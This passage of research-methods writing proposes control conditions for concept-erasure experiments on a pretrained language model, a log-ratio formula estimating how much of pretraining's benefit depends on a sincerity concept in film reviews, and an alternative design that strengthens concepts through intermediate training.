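Removing a random subspace is a poor control. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, a random four-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of the variation in the activations, so removing it will rarely do any harm. A better control is to erase another concept that the task doesn't need, such as whether the film is a comedy. The two erasures should remove the same number of dimensions and the same share of the variation, and they should make the model equally worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment should also include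 a second task that needs the control concept but not sincerity. If each erasure slows learning mainly on the task that needs the erased concept, general damage to the model can't be the explanation.

The result would be a learning curve for each network, from perhaps 25 reviews up to many thousands, repeated with different random samples. Let n be the number of examples each network needs to reach a fixed accuracy. The share of pretraining's benefit that depends on the concept is then roughly

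share = ln(n_concept / n_control) / ln(n_scratch / n_control)

where "scratch" is a network without pretraining. If the control network needs 250 reviews, the one without sincerity 2,000 and the one from scratch 20,000, the share is ln 8 / ln 80, or 47%. A share near zero would mean that the concept makes no difference. A share near 100% would mean that losing this one concept costs as much as losing all of pretraining, even though the network keeps its well-scaled weights and its general skills, such as copying.

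Researchers can also strengthen a concept instead of erasing it, which avoids most of the damage that erasure causes. Lovering and colleagues suggested training a model on an intermediate task to make a feature more extractable before the final fine-tuning. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model to recognise irony and another to recognise comedies, for the same number of steps. If the irony copy then needed fewer reviews than the other to learn the reviewers' real opinions, and the comedy copy needed fewer for a task about genre, the most likely reason would be the concept each had been trained to recognise.
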